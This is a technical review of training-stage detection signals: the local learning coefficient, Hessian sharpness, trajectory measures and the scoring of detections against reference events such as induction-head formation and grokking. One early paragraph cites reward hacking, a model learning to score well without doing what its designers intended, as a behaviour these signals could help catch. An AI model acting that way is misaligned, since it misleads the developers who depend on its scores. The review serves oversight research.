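# Hessian spectra, trajectory principal components, representation similarity and the learning coefficient as signals of stage change in neural network training

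## What counts as a training stage and what a signal of it must do

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and changes them slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Each step computes the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a short way downhill. To study training afterwards, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. The loss as a function of all the parameters is called the loss landscape. For a network with three million parameters, this is a surface over a three-million-dimensional space, and training traces a path across it.

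Training often progresses unevenly. A stage is a period of training in which one kind of internal structure or behaviour develops, and a transition is an abrupt or gradual change from one internal solution to another. Researchers have proposed several signals of transitions that can be computed from checkpoints or the training run: the local learning coefficient, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, principal components of the training trajectory, similarity of representations between checkpoints, and gradient statistics. Whether any of these signals works depends on what counts as a stage and how detections are scored.

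### What the loss curve leaves out

The loss is sometimes enough to detect a transition, but it can also hide one, because a language model's loss curve averages prediction error over many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the emergence of a skill such as arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on that average. Better predictions of some tokens can also cancel out worse predictions of others. They tracked individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and found that, over one transition, the model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

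The inside of a network can also change while the loss stays level. The usual loss for a classifier, the cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples, and many different internal computations can produce the same average. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a small network 20 times on an arithmetic task and examined a window of steps fixed in advance. Within that window, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the network kept getting every training example right, while its accuracy on examples kept out of training rose from zero to above 90%. Their update rule probably contributed to this change, because it moves the parameters by a fixed distance however small the gradient is, whereas plain gradient descent takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks.

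AI safety researchers worry that a dangerous behaviour could form abruptly in this way. Olsson and colleagues give the example of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. With a signal of internal reorganization, developers would know which checkpoints to examine, ideally before the behaviour appears in tests.

### Behaviour, mechanism and geometry

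"Stage change" can mean a change in behaviour, mechanism or geometry. A change in behaviour is a change in the network's outputs, such as its accuracy on some class of inputs. A change in mechanism is a change in the computation that produces those outputs. Researchers establish it by reverse-engineering the parameters or by ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what the network can no longer do. A change in geometry is a change in the shape of the loss landscape around the current parameters, such as how sharply it curves or how far the parameters can vary without affecting the loss.

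A network's mechanism and its test loss can change at different times. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in full how a small transformer adds numbers. The circuit for addition formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. (Each epoch, or pass over the training data, was one step in this experiment.) Even "mechanism" may be too coarse a term. At each snapshot, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to a network's hidden features, using only the training examples. The refitted version reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so the features were ready before the network's own output layer used them well.

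Some researchers define stages by geometry. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed stage boundaries where the curve of the local learning coefficient levels off, then looked for what had changed inside the network. They could identify a corresponding change for most stages, but not for the last stage in each of their two networks. The geometry may have shifted without any reorganization, or their other measurements may have missed one, and the geometry alone can't settle which. Because a signal can't be tested against stages it was used to define, the test needs an independent account of what changed.

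### Four settings where the change is known

Such accounts exist for a handful of small systems, and four of them recur throughout the literature.

The most language-like transition is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated patterns. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so the position of B carries information about A. The later head, at the second A, uses that information to find B and copies it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a standard one-layer transformer cannot do this because B and the second A initially share no information. Olsson and colleagues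 test for the mechanism directly by feeding the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and scoring each head on whether it attends to the token that followed the current one in the previous repetition. The transition is the abrupt rise of that score. It appears in the model's behaviour as in-context learning, which they measure as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative number means the model gains more from the longer context. Hoogland and colleagues studied this transition in a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters and only attention between its input and output layers.

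In-context linear regression replaces text with synthetic data. Each sequence has a hidden vector t, and the transformer sees pairs (x, y) in which y is the dot product of t and x plus some noise. It must predict the next y from the pairs so far. When every sequence gets a freshly drawn t, as in the version that Hoogland and colleagues used, the transition of interest runs from ignoring the pairs and predicting zero to inferring t from them. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, instead drew t from a fixed list of M vectors, and this sets up a competition between two known solutions. Ridge regression estimates the hidden vector by regularized least squares,

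t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y collect the pairs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. It works for any t. The other solution, the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor or dMMSE, takes a weighted average of the M listed vectors, with weights proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of squared errors that a listed vector makes on the pairs so far. This predictor has lower error on the listed vectors and higher error on all others. For intermediate M the transformer approaches ridge regression early in training and later turns towards dMMSE. Both solutions are explicit formulas, so a researcher can compute at any checkpoint how far the network's outputs lie from each. That is a reference for behaviour, though. It leaves open how the network computes either answer.

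The toy model of superposition is smaller still. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, with the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used it to study how a network can store more features than it has hidden dimensions, with some interference between them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that with m hidden dimensions and n features, up to m features can be at right angles to each other; beyond m they must overlap, and the network may represent only some of them or all n. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used two hidden dimensions, so that each feature is an arrow in the plane and the solution can be drawn. They proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the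 loss, places where the gradient vanishes. With six features, a typical transition would go from a pentagon, with one feature missing, to a hexagon with all six, lowering the loss from 0.069 to 0.048. Transitions in this model usually appear in the loss as a plateau followed by a sudden drop, so they are easier to detect than those in the other three settings.

Grokking is when a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers a and b and must output a + b modulo 113. It trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and fits them quickly, but does badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rises to near 100%. The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation, using five frequencies. The researchers used these frequencies to define two measures. Restricted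 loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they are removed. A network that has only memorized its training pairs barely depends on these frequencies, so a rising excluded loss means the network is starting to rely on the addition algorithm.

Such numbers are called progress measures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive them from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They work well as reference events but poorly for detecting stage changes during training, because nobody knows the five frequencies until training is over. Researchers therefore also look for signals that need no knowledge of the task. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* states that the most reliable existing detectors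 all require an understanding of the mechanism.

### From a curve to a detection

Computing a signal at every checkpoint gives a curve, and detecting a stage change requires a rule for picking particular steps from that curve. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, take its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and mark the steps where the slope is close to zero. *Change Point Detection with Generative Models* (2026), from the statistical literature on finding abrupt changes in time series, instead marks every peak of a score. On a curve that is flat, rises and then flattens again, the slope rule puts a boundary in each flat period, while a rule that looks for the fastest change puts one boundary in the middle of the rise. Two signals with very similar curves can therefore seem to disagree if they are scored under different rules.

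The reference event must also be a single training step, but a transition spans many steps. Suppose a signal raised an alarm at epoch 5,000 of the grokking run above, 3,600 epochs after the circuit starts to form and 4,400 epochs before the test loss starts to fall. The alarm would be late detection of the first event but early warning of the second, so the reference event should be chosen before anyone looks at the signal. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) criticize others in their field for running a detector on real data and then arguing that the locations it found correspond to known events. The stage divisions of Hoogland and colleagues are open to some of the same criticism, because they set the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes. Some of the measurements they used, particularly those for induction heads, came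 from earlier work, which limits how freely they could choose measurements to fit the boundaries.

No detector will hit the exact step, so the comparison needs a tolerance. van den Burg and Williams count an event as detected if a mark falls within a fixed margin of it. Each mark and each event can count only once, so several marks around one event count as a single detection. A fixed margin doesn't suit training runs well because stages can differ greatly in length. The first stage in Hoogland and colleagues' language model lasted 900 steps and the fourth lasted 8,500, so a margin of 1,000 steps would be longer than the entire first stage but strict for the fourth. The tolerance also shouldn't be finer than the spacing of the checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 points in time for their large models, and they noted that coincidence in timing is weaker evidence at that resolution.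 Some methods also detect changes late because of how they work. A score that compares two windows of data, for example, tends to peak only once the later window lies entirely after the change. *CHASM* (2026), another work on change points, deals with this by allowing separate margins before and after the event and by distinguishing a late detection from a missed one.

Given these choices, the miss rate is the share of events that no mark matches. The false-alarm rate here is the share of marks that match no event. Lead time is the step of the event minus the step at which the alarm became available. The alarm step is easy to get wrong because smoothing usually uses checkpoints from after the boundary, and an alarm that depends on them was not available at the boundary.

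Suppose a 10,000-step run has three true events, at steps 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000. The tolerance is 300 steps either way. The signal marks four boundaries, each available as soon as training reaches the marked step.

| Boundary marked | Nearest true event | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 2,000 | 100 steps early | hit |
| 3,400 | 2,000 | 1,400 steps late | false alarm |
| 5,200 | 5,000 | 200 steps late | hit |
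| 6,700 | 8,000 | 1,300 steps early | false alarm |
| none within tolerance | 8,000 | – | miss |

There are two hits, one miss and two false alarms. The miss rate is 1/3 and the false-alarm rate 2/4, and only one of the hits came before its event, by 100 steps. This result is weaker than it may look, because the three tolerance windows cover 1,800 of the 10,000 steps, and at least two of four randomly placed marks would fall inside them about 15% of the time. Widening the tolerance to 1,300 steps would turn the mark at 6,700 into a hit with a long lead, and the signal would have detected all three events with one false alarm, but the windows would cover 78% of the run.

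## The case for degeneracy, measured by the local learning coefficient

The parameters of a neural network can often move in many directions without changing its loss. Degeneracy is the extent of that freedom near a given point. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the journal version of the study whose stage boundaries served as an example above, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the stages of training are periods in which degeneracy rises or falls. They describe their evidence for the link as suggestive. If they are right, degeneracy would be a convenient signal, because measuring it takes only the parameters, the loss and some data.

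### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, puts a number on degeneracy. Let w* be a local minimum of the loss ℓ. Choose a small threshold ε and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ℓ(w*) + ε. The volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC expresses how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the number λ in

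V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. In the simplest case m is 1 and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. Halving the threshold then divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits of information to specify a parameter to within half the error. A low λ means that plenty of volume remains as the threshold tightens, which is what a degenerate landscape looks like.

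A quadratic bowl in d dimensions gives the reference value. Write the loss as ℓ(w*) + a₁x₁² + … + a_d x_d², where xᵢ is the displacement along axis i and every aᵢ is positive. The points with excess loss of at most ε fill an ellipsoid that reaches a distance of √(ε/aᵢ) along axis i. Its volume is the volume C_d of a unit ball multiplied by all of these distances:

V(ε) = C_d · √(ε/a₁) ⋯ √(ε/a_d) = C_d · ε^(d/2) / √(a₁ ⋯ a_d).

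The exponent is d/2. Each direction contributes ½, and the steepness of the bowl affects only the constant. If one parameter has no effect on the loss, the set's width along that axis doesn't depend on ε, and the LLC drops to (d − 1)/2. A direction along which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, for example as the fourth power of distance, contributes between 0 and ½. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters that affect the loss. For a language model with 3,355,016 parameters, a landscape with no degeneracy would have an LLC of about 1.7 million.

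The LLC also doesn't depend on how the network is parameterized. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature of the loss without changing any output. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the exponent.

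### Why degeneracy might change in steps

The idea that degeneracy governs stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameters. It begins with a prior, and as samples arrive it shifts probability towards the parameters that predict them well. The result after n samples is the posterior. The share of the posterior in a region W around a minimum w* depends on the region's free energy,

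F_n = −ln ∫_W exp(−nℓ_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where ℓ_n is the average loss on the n samples and φ is the prior. A lower free energy means a larger share. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the branch of statistics called singular learning theory, showed that under certain technical conditions and for large n

F_n ≈ nℓ_n(w*) + λ ln n,

with an error that grows only like ln ln n. The loss is multiplied by n and the LLC only by ln n, so accuracy counts for more, relative to degeneracy, as the data accumulate.

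Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 10 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens near n = 9,100. At 5,000 samples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 50 relative to A, but its higher LLC raises it by 85, so nearly all of the posterior is at A. At 20,000 samples, the better fit lowers it by 200 and the higher LLC raises it by only 99. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds switch abruptly, from about 150 to 1 in favour of A to 150 to 1 in favour of B within roughly 1,100 samples.

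This is only an analogy for training by gradient descent. A posterior can shift from A to B however far apart they are, because it covers all parameters at once. An optimizer holds one set of parameters and has to move through the space between them, so it may stay at A long after B has the lower free energy, or never reach B. The n in the formula is the number of samples the posterior is conditioned on, not the number of training steps. According to Lau and colleagues, rigorous results on how the LLC influences which solutions a model favours exist only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that the influence extends to gradient training. Hoogland and colleagues also leave the general connection open, but they borrow from the Bayesian picture the expectation that a network should settle briefly around one solution before moving to the next, and that the LLC curve should level off while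 the network is settled. Chen and colleagues had already seen sudden changes in the estimated LLC during gradient training of their small autoencoder.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in three million dimensions, so Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula instead. Rearranged, it gives λ as (F_n − nℓ_n(w*)) / ln n. The free energy is itself an intractable integral, but an earlier result of Watanabe's provides a substitute. If one draws parameters from a flattened version of the posterior, in which an inverse temperature β = 1/ln n multiplies the loss, then the average of nℓ_n over those draws matches the free energy in its leading terms. Substituting this average gives the estimator:

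λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint).

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with deliberate noise. The sampler starts at the checkpoint w* and repeatedly changes its parameters w by

Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ∇ℓ_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η.

Here ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data. The gradient term moves the sampler towards lower loss, the noise moves it at random, and the term with γ pulls it back towards the checkpoint. The sampler records the loss at each step. Researchers usually discard the early steps, average the remaining losses over several independent chains, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ. If the loss landscape around the checkpoint is degenerate, the noise rarely raises the loss much, so the estimate is low.

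A single quadratic direction shows why the scaling is right. Let the loss along it be ½hx², so that h is the curvature. Without the pull towards the checkpoint, the excess loss averages 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the correct contribution of ½. With the pull, the contribution becomes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

This estimate depends on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. Under the settings that Hoogland and colleagues list for their language model, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction makes half of its full contribution at a curvature of about 4.6. Flatter directions contribute less, which helps explain why the estimates for that model are on the order of 100 rather than 1.7 million.

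The researcher has to choose three settings for the sampler. The step size η matters most in practice, according to Lau and colleagues. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't travel far enough in the steps available and the estimate comes out too low, and if it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable. The temperature sets how far above the checkpoint's loss the sampler ranges. Hoogland and colleagues found the theoretical value impractical because for large n it forces a tiny step size and long chains. They sampled at a much higher temperature, replacing n/ln n with m/ln m, where m is the batch size. For batches of 100, that gives the 21.7 above. The localization strength γ keeps the sampler near the checkpoint, but too high a value outweighs the gradient, and the estimate no longer depends on the shape of the landscape.

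Plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps reveals three kinds of failure. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the step size is too small, the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends. If the localization is too weak, the sampler escapes to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues also checked their settings on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can diverge near the beginning.

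For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession, are an exception because theorists have an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the exact values closely, including at minima found by ordinary training. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most of these runs reached a training loss of zero, yet the ones with lower LLC estimates had higher test accuracy, so the estimates reflected differences between runs that the training loss did not. The conditions for the linear networks were favourable, though, since each chain ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and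 only the last tenth counted, while the chains for the language model ran for 200 steps.

### Drawing the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC estimates to divide training into stages with the slope rule described earlier, which puts a boundary wherever the smoothed curve is nearly flat. They smooth the estimates with a Gaussian process, a method for fitting a curve to noisy points, and measure time on a logarithmic scale because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.

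The slope has to pass through zero at a peak or a trough, so the boundary there is clear. A curve that rises, pauses and rises again may never have a slope of exactly zero, so the researchers count a pause as a boundary if the size of the slope reaches a local minimum below a set tolerance. The changes in the LLC from stage to stage (listed below) imply that each of their two networks has two boundaries at a peak or trough and two at a pause, so half of the internal boundaries depend on the tolerance. The researchers say that the result is also sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the choice between training steps and their logarithm. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement.

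### The stages in two small transformers

The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each and was trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens. The regression model has 51,717 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on the in-context linear regression task. The boundary rule divided each model's training into five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What developed |
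|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | use of position; common short phrases |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing identified |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicting zero whatever the examples |
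| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | worse results on unusually large inputs; weights collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same, with the collapse spreading to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing identified |

Some changes in the language model coincide closely with stage boundaries. At the boundary around step 900, its predictions came closest to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data. Deleting the model's information about token positions had made almost no difference to its loss before this boundary, but did increasing damage afterward. Other changes span the boundaries. The scores of the two previous-token heads in the induction circuit rose through both LM3 and LM4. The heads that would later form the circuit began to use each other's output during LM2, before this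 was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

A one-layer language model went through the same change, from single-token predictions to using position and short phrases, at step 900. But this was its second boundary, after one at about step 400, and the LLC decreased between those two steps. Hoogland and colleagues didn't closely investigate why.

The regression model's stages LR3 and LR4 are the best evidence for the LLC. The test loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, while the LLC estimate fell by 56. During this period, many weights in the network's normalization layers fell almost to zero. These weights multiply the components of the network's internal signal. When one of them is zero, the parameters that act on that component have little or no effect on the output, so they can vary freely, which is what degeneracy means. Training used no penalty on large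 weights, so the loss had no explicit term favoring this simplification. The researchers' argument requires weights of exactly zero, whereas real weights only come close, and the researchers don't know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the LLC estimate.

Theory doesn't explain the stages in which the LLC falls well either. In the Bayesian transition worked through above, the loss falls and the LLC rises. At equal loss, the free energy formula does favour the solution with the lower LLC, but it does so for every n greater than 1, so an ideal Bayesian learner would not have concentrated on the more complex solution first.

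In the stages where the LLC estimate rises, much of the rise reflects the fall in loss. The estimate is nβ times the gap between the sampled parameters' average loss and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls and the sampled parameters' average loss doesn't. For the regression model, nβ was 66.7, so the fall of 2.21 in the loss over LR2 would by itself raise the estimate by 147. The reported rise was 149. For LR1, the calculated rise is 21.3 and the reported rise was 21.4. The fall in loss over LM4, when the induction heads formed, would raise the language model's estimate by 8.7, and the reported rise was 8.62. The net change in the estimate over each of these three stages therefore adds little information to the change in loss. The calculation is approximate because it uses the test loss in place of the loss on the sampler's own data. The estimate doesn't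 have to follow the loss this closely, since the sampled parameters' average loss can fall too, as it did in LM1.

The result is different for LR3 and LR4. The small improvement in the checkpoint's loss would by itself have raised the estimate by 8, but the estimate fell by 56. The neighbours' average loss must therefore have dropped by almost 1, about eight times as much as the checkpoint's own. The network's performance hardly changed, but it became far more tolerant of noise in its parameters, which a loss curve cannot show.

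Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them the rule split LM5 in two. All five regression models went through the same five stages with very little variation. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve isn't an accident of one run. It is weaker evidence for what each stage means, because the interpretations in the table are for the original runs. LR5 is also doubtful as a stage, because estimates for the same regression checkpoints vary with the sampler's random seed by a standard deviation of 4.2 on average, more than the 3.56 by which the LLC rose in LR5. The researchers use the same noise at every checkpoint, though, so differences along the curve are probably more reliable than that comparison suggests.

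### Measuring one head or one kind of text

A single number for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of two-layer language model and narrowed the measurement in two ways. For the weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the same network but computes the loss on a different body of text, such as computer code. The two can be combined to study how much a given head matters for a given kind of data.

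The LLC curves for the individual heads began alike and then separated. Wang and colleagues had sorted the heads by behaviour into those that attend to the previous token, those that attend to the current token, induction heads, and the rest, which they called multigram heads because they help predict common groups of tokens. When they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the LLC curves alone, the clusters matched these types. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorized more groups of tokens, while those with a lower LLC followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

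This is a better test than drawing the boundaries and then searching for changes, because the account of what each head does didn't rely on the LLC. Wang and colleagues also made predictions about code. Because code often repeats names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on the full training data, and multigram heads that specialize in patterns uncommon in code to have a lower one. Both predictions held. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the full data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The researchers inferred that it had specialized in patterns typical of code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This was less true when they disabled the other induction head.

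The refined measurements also separate events that the whole-network stages combine. The head-level curves show that the two induction heads developed in-context learning at different times. In another experiment, the researchers measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. From about LM3 onwards, these LLCs fell relative to those on the full training data. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the heads losing some of their information about simple patterns. This led them to evidence for a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers jointly predict more complex groups of tokens.

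These results all come from networks with 16 heads. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the LLC estimates but don't claim that the individual values are accurate. If one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true LLC is probably higher too, which is enough to compare heads at a given checkpoint.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never one, because the loss still slopes downhill from it. About half of any small ball around such a checkpoint has a lower loss than the checkpoint itself, so V(ε) approaches a fixed positive volume as ε shrinks, and the exponent in the volume formula would be zero no matter what the network had learned. Positive estimates at such checkpoints therefore measure something other than the LLC as defined.

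Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and respond mainly with empirical evidence. Estimates in deep linear networks were accurate at parameters found by training, which may not have been exact minima. Chen and colleagues got sensible results throughout training in their autoencoder, and the transformers gave stable estimates when the localization was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be because the estimator measures the LLC of a different landscape, one in which the current checkpoint is at equilibrium. They leave identifying that landscape to future work.

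The evidence from linear networks covers the end of training better than the middle, where the stage boundaries are. Strong localization is also a drawback, because a chain's stability is then partly a result of the pull toward the trained weights. For chains that escape or blow up, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping the localization strength γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps and longer chains, but the estimates for the language model used a γ of 100.

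A slope can also change the estimate without any change in degeneracy. Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate g in some direction. The sampler then settles an average distance of nβg/γ downhill, where the loss is lower by nβg²/γ, which lowers the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ. With the language model's settings, this reduction is 4.7g², so a slope of 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the entire fall in LM3. A dip of that size could therefore come from a steeper slope at the checkpoint as easily as from a more degenerate landscape, and the LLC curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

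## The case for curvature, measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalues

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters, is a natural alternative to the LLC for checkpoints from the middle of training. It exists wherever the loss is twice differentiable, while the LLC exists only at a minimum. A slope in the loss can distort an LLC estimate, but adding a constant slope to a function doesn't change its second derivatives. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is also closely linked to the optimizer. For plain gradient descent, the learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient at each step) can be used to predict the value at which the sharpness will level off.

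### Curvature without the matrix

Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A negative eigenvalue means the loss bends downward. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the rank is the number of eigenvalues that aren't zero. For example, the loss 10x² + ½y² has eigenvalues of 20 and 1, so its sharpness is 20, its trace is 21 and its rank is 2.

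For the language model with 3,355,016 parameters, the Hessian has about 11 trillion entries and would fill 45 terabytes. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) explains how to avoid storing it. For any fixed vector v, the product Hv is the gradient of gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the loss, and computing it takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient. Power iteration uses only these products. It starts with a random v, replaces it with Hv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the direction whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude comes to dominate. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, the ratio of the larger one's part to the other grows by a factor of 8,000 in three rounds, but if they are 20 and 19, the same growth takes about 175 rounds. Once v has settled, vᵀHv is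 the eigenvalue.

Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 estimates the Hessian's trace. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) describes stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the whole distribution of eigenvalues from a small number of random vectors. A researcher still has to choose the data and the number of rounds, but has no temperature or localization strength to tune, and can easily check a computed eigenvector v by testing whether Hv is a multiple of v. The main problem is that power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which could be negative.

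### A few steep directions and a nearly flat bulk

The Hessian spectrum of a neural network typically has a large spike at zero, a bulk skewed to the right and some outliers, according to *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019). The Hessian is the sum of two matrices. The first depends on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters, and the second on how the outputs curve. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) traced the outliers of an image classifier to the first matrix and most of the bulk to the second.

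In classifiers, the number of outlier eigenvalues roughly equals the number of classes. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, tracked the space spanned by the Hessian's top ten eigenvectors in several ten-class image classifiers. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much this space at one training step overlapped with the corresponding space at later steps. For their smallest network, two unrelated ten-dimensional spaces would score about 0.0001. After roughly 100 training steps, the overlap stayed substantial even with much later steps, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The gradient also moved almost entirely into the space spanned by the top ten.

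Curvature clearly marks the transition in which the top space settles early. The space changes so little afterwards that it would probably be of little use for detecting later stages. This result may not carry over to language models, which choose among thousands of tokens rather than ten classes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that the steepest directions did not stay in place in a small model with attention. *Taming Curvature* (2026), however, proves that the leading direction moves slowly in large transformers, but the proof assumes a gap between the largest eigenvalue and the next. If several large eigenvalues are close together, their eigenvectors can rotate quickly even while the space they span stays fixed. Gur-Ari and colleagues sometimes saw such rotation.

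### Sharpness and the learning rate

Curvature limits how large a step gradient descent can take without diverging. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the parameters jump across the minimum and land farther from it each time. With a curvature of 20, gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09, where the factor is −0.8, and diverges at 0.11, where it is −1.2.

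Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural networks tend to approach this limit by themselves. They computed each gradient on the whole training set to avoid noise from sampling batches. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reached 2/η before rising that far. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over longer periods while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stability.

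For the same network and data, a learning rate of 0.01 therefore puts the plateau at 200, and 0.005 puts it at 400. In one run, the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off at 200. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near 300. Adding a standard form of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 380. Sharpness rises more in deeper or narrower networks and on harder tasks, and some networks never reach the threshold.

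The plateau makes stages harder to detect. The slope rule would put a boundary where the sharpness levels off and others around each change in the learning rate, whether or not the network had reorganized. While the sharpness stays at the threshold, it may also not reflect a real reorganization. A fall in sharpness can be misleading too. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops late in training because the network becomes more confident. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, that curvature falls to about a ninth of its value, even if the network reaches its answers in the same way.

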